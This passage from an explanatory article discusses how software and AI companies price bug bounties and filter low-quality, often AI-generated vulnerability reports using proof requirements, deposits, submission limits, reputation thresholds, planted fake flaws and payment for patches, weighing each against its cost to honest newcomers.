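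The value in the formula counts only what the company wouldn't soon have found itself. Anyone, including the owner, can run an AI scanner on open-source code. Google has its own tools, so it has little reason to pay outsiders to run similar ones on code it published. It still pays for security improvements to its open-source projects through a separate program, Patch Rewards.

Outsiders can't read the code behind a hosted product such as ChatGPT, so their attacks are more likely to show the company something its own scanners missed. But Sophos argues that makers of closed software have an even larger advantage if they use AI on their own code, because only they can see all of it. If OpenAI did this, it would find many of the simple flaws first, which is another reason for it to put the new money into flaws above low severity.

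Higher bounties are also safer when reports are easy to check. OpenAI pays extra for reliable proof and, according to Pogorelec, uses AI in-house to reproduce reported flaws. A volunteer project can't simply pay for more checking. If a team can spend 40 hours a week on triage and each report takes eight, it can handle five reports a week. If seven arrive each week, the backlog grows by about 100 reports a year, and severe flaws may wait behind trivial ones. Changing the bounty wouldn't fix the backlog, and raising it would probably make the backlog worse.

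In spring 2026, Google cut some Chrome rewards and raised some Android rewards. It still expected its total payments for the year to exceed 2025's record, according to SecurityWeek. So the October pause doesn't mean that Google has given up on paying outside researchers.

A small AI company should probably pay for a short list of serious outcomes, such as leaking another customer's conversations, and accept all other reports without pay. Even unpaid reports take time to check, so the company should also say which ones it will answer.

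### Filters and the newcomers they keep out

Filters raise the share of valid reports by making bad ones harder or more expensive to send. They also stop some honest people from reporting, usually newcomers first.

#### Required proof

The most common filter is a working demonstration. Google now prefers short Chrome reports with little more than a reproducer (a file or script that triggers the flaw) and anything else its staff need to confirm the flaw, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. Sophos suggests automatically replaying each demonstration on a clean copy of the product before anyone reads the report.

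Automatic replay could save a lot of money. Suppose 5% of reports are valid, a replay costs $2, and 20% of reports pass it, including all the valid ones. The company spends $2 on every report and another $200 on each one that passes, an average of $42 per report. Triage then costs $840 per valid flaw instead of $4,000. The saving will be smaller if some real flaws fail the replay because they depend on unusual settings.

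Prompt injections and jailbreaks should suit this method, since running the same attack 20 times on a model is easy to automate and would show how often the attack works. A person would still have to judge how much harm the result could do, and for a biology jailbreak that person may need to be a biologist.

A demonstration is also weaker evidence of a vulnerability than it used to be. Stenberg writes that building one was once a complicated part of a researcher's work and now takes "just a prompt or two". A demonstration can show that something happens without showing that it would hurt anyone. Many of the 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner came with demonstrations and proposed patches, and most still weren't vulnerabilities.

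This filter excludes people who notice a flaw but can't program, such as an office worker whose chatbot displays a stranger's files. Wang and colleagues thought many of Google's occasional reporters also came across flaws by accident. A company can keep these people by offering a separate form for accidental discoveries, with no demonstration required and perhaps a small reward.

Requiring stricter proof also creates a legal problem, because companies have usually told researchers to stop at the first sign of a flaw to keep them away from customers' data. Sophos expects programs to give trusted researchers controlled ways to go further. Newcomers would face the higher standard without the access needed to meet it, unless companies give everyone a test account filled with fake data.

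#### Deposits

A company could ask for a small deposit with each report and return it if the report is valid, even if it is a duplicate. HackerOne already does something a little like this by deducting reputation points for bad reports, but someone with a new account has no reputation to lose.

With a $500 bounty, a $20 deposit that is forfeited on invalid reports would deter people from sending unchecked AI output but not newcomers doing ordinary research. Bugcrowd newcomers in 2019 earned a reward on about 6% of their submissions, and 57% were invalid. At those rates, they would gain $30 and lose $11.40 per report on average, so reporting would still be worthwhile. If unchecked AI output had a 1% chance of a reward and a 2% chance of being valid, the sender would gain $5 and lose $19.60 on average.

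These averages hide differences between researchers, though. For a student in India, $20 may be several days' spending money, and some teenagers have no way to pay online. A deposit also requires trust, because the company that decides whether a report is valid would keep the money if it rejected the report. Giving forfeited deposits to charity would remove that conflict of interest. Refunding deposits for honest mistakes, but not for fabricated reports, would scare off fewer beginners. Well-funded operators of automated agents could easily afford $20, but the deposit would still give them a reason to check their results before submitting.

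#### Limits on submissions

Limits on how many reports a person can send mainly affect people who send dozens and do little harm to a newcomer with one good finding. According to Sophos, Bugcrowd has introduced rate controls and permanently bans accounts that farm submissions. A limit of three open reports at a time would push someone with 100 AI-generated findings to choose the best three, so that person would do part of the triage.

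The same limit would slow a productive expert, who might hold back a serious flaw while three minor reports are pending. Exempting severe flaws would solve that, but everyone would then call their reports severe. Letting a researcher swap an open report for a more important one might work better. People can also get around limits by opening more accounts.

Stenberg has suggested also requiring a minimum account age. This would stop accounts opened for a single burst of spam, but it would also turn away newcomers who have just found their first flaw. If they have to wait 30 days to report it, the flaw stays open for that time, or they may post it online.

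#### Reputation thresholds

Requiring a record of valid reports blocks more newcomers than any of these measures. Node.js now requires a minimum HackerOne score, and private programs choose whom to invite. Requiring a record with the same project would be even worse, because most people who report flaws to projects like curl have never sent them anything before, according to Stenberg.

A reputation threshold is also slower to adapt when tools improve. Someone whose AI-written reports failed in 2025 may be sending excellent ones a year later with a better model, but the old score still counts against them. It would help to give recent reports more weight, and to use reputation to decide who gets the fastest answer while letting everyone else submit one report at a time.

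Sophos describes a trap for people who report flaws without checking them. A program could plant plausible but fake flaws that no genuine research should turn up, and flag anyone who reports them. Sophos credits the idea to the security researcher Gadi Evron, who suggested it half-jokingly. The trap needs no minimum score, so honest newcomers could still take part. But a beginner who trusts a scanner too much might report the same fake flaw as a spammer, so a first offense should probably bring a warning instead of a ban.

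#### Payment for fixes

Some programs avoid the flood of reports by paying for fixes. Stenberg asks reporters to include a patch because even one that is 80% right saves the maintainers work. Reporters who have to understand the code well enough to fix it are also less likely to send nonsense.

AI has weakened this filter as well. In August 2026, researchers at the password company 1Password tested patches written by AI and found that 49% left at least one way to exploit the flaw, according to TechRadar. Another 20% fixed the flaw but changed how the application behaved, and only about a quarter were clean. A company that pays for patches could therefore receive thousands of bad ones, and a patch can take longer to check than a report.

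Paying only after the project has accepted the patch protects the company's money but not reviewers' time. It also makes the researcher wait, and in an open-source project, a public patch can reveal the flaw to attackers before users have updated.

This filter favors professional programmers over people who are good at finding flaws. It would be hardest on those who find jailbreaks, because nobody outside the company can retrain a hosted model or change its safety filters. An AI company that paid only for finished repairs would exclude almost everyone who studies its model from outside, but it could pay extra for a suggested defense or a set of test prompts.
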